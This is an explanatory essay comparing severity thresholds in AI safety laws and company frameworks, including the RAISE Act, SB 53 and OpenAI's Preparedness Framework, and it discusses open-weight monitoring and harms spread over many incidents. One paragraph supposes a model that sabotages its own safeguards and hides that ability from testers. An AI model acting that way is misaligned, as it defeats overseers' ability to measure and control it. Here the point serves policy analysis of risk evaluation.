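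New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, which emphasizes published plans and incident reports.

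| Rule | Severity bar | Speed or reversibility | Risks addressed in advance | Left to monitoring or other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Required | Biological and chemical, cyber, self-improvement | Persuasion |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Not required | CBRN, cyber, loss of control | Manipulation, mostly |
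| Meta (2025) | Catastrophic, without a number | Required | Cyber, chemical and biological | Harms below that bar |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic, with examples like OpenAI's in 2023 | Not required | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research | Fraud, election misinformation |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Severe, without a number | Not required | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research, evading control | Harms below that bar |
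| EU Code (2025) | Significant effect on the EU, without a number | Considered | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Incidents after release, which developers must report |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Not required | CBRN help, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Harms spread over many incidents |
| RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 100 killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | Not required | CBRN weapons, autonomous crimes | Harms below that bar |

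### Monitoring models that nobody can recall

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models as a whole and not immediately restrict the publication of model parameters. It thought the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed indicators of danger, and restrict future models if the risks grew.

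This policy kept the benefits of open research and avoided restricting models that were not yet dangerous. But because nobody can recall published copies, monitoring could protect people only from later models. The policy therefore needed indicators that would give a warning before a developer published the first dangerous model.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind that report in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models, partly because American models might otherwise lose influence to foreign ones. The plan kept some monitoring by asking a federal testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but the policy's main aim had changed from monitoring open-weight models to promoting them.

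### Risks that the tests miss

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of its criteria, so assessors can miss a risk that qualifies by misjudging a single criterion. If they have a 90% chance of judging each criterion correctly and their errors are independent, they will track a risk that meets all five only about 59% of the time. This strictness also keeps out false alarms. OpenAI wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and a list of 50 vague dangers could take staff away from the few that might kill thousands of people.

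Measurability is the hardest of the five tests to justify as a condition for prevention. OpenAI has a practical reason for it, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But a danger is no smaller when researchers lack a good way to measure it. A model that could sabotage its own safeguards might be among the most dangerous, and that ability is hard to measure partly because the model could hide it.

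The Research Categories reduce this problem. If a model reaches High in a tracked area, OpenAI must also show that its safeguards would withstand any ability the model has to undermine them. This requirement does not cover a model that is below every tracked threshold, or one that OpenAI has wrongly placed there. For such models, developers can use precautions that do not depend on a test result, such as keeping all frontier training off the internet.

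OpenAI has also proposed a more general kind of threshold, which has not yet become a rule. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for shared standards among developers. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive levels of overall capability. OpenAI thinks these levels could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The levels would not require a separate test for every danger, so they could cover risks that the five tests exclude. But perplexity alone cannot distinguish a model that is good at designing viruses from one that is good at translating novels.

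Single-incident definitions miss a different group of harms, those spread over many events. If criminals used an AI model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the limit in California's SB 53. But SB 53 does not define a single incident, so whether the loss counted would depend on whether officials treated the thefts as one incident or 200,000. Unemployment or a gradual loss of political influence would be even less likely to qualify, because no single event causes either.

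Lawmakers had reasons to accept that gap. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so a narrow law like SB 53 had a better chance of passing. A single event also has a date, a place and a group of victims, which makes it easier for investigators to decide whether a developer contributed and when it should have reported the problem. A duty to report an imminent danger within 24 hours makes little sense for a change that takes ten years. Employment, consumer and election laws cover some of the slower harms, though lawmakers mostly wrote them without AI in mind. To fill the gap, a law would have to count total harm over a period, such as all losses from one model in a year. Lowering the limit from 50 casualties to ten would not be enough, since each small event could still fall below it.
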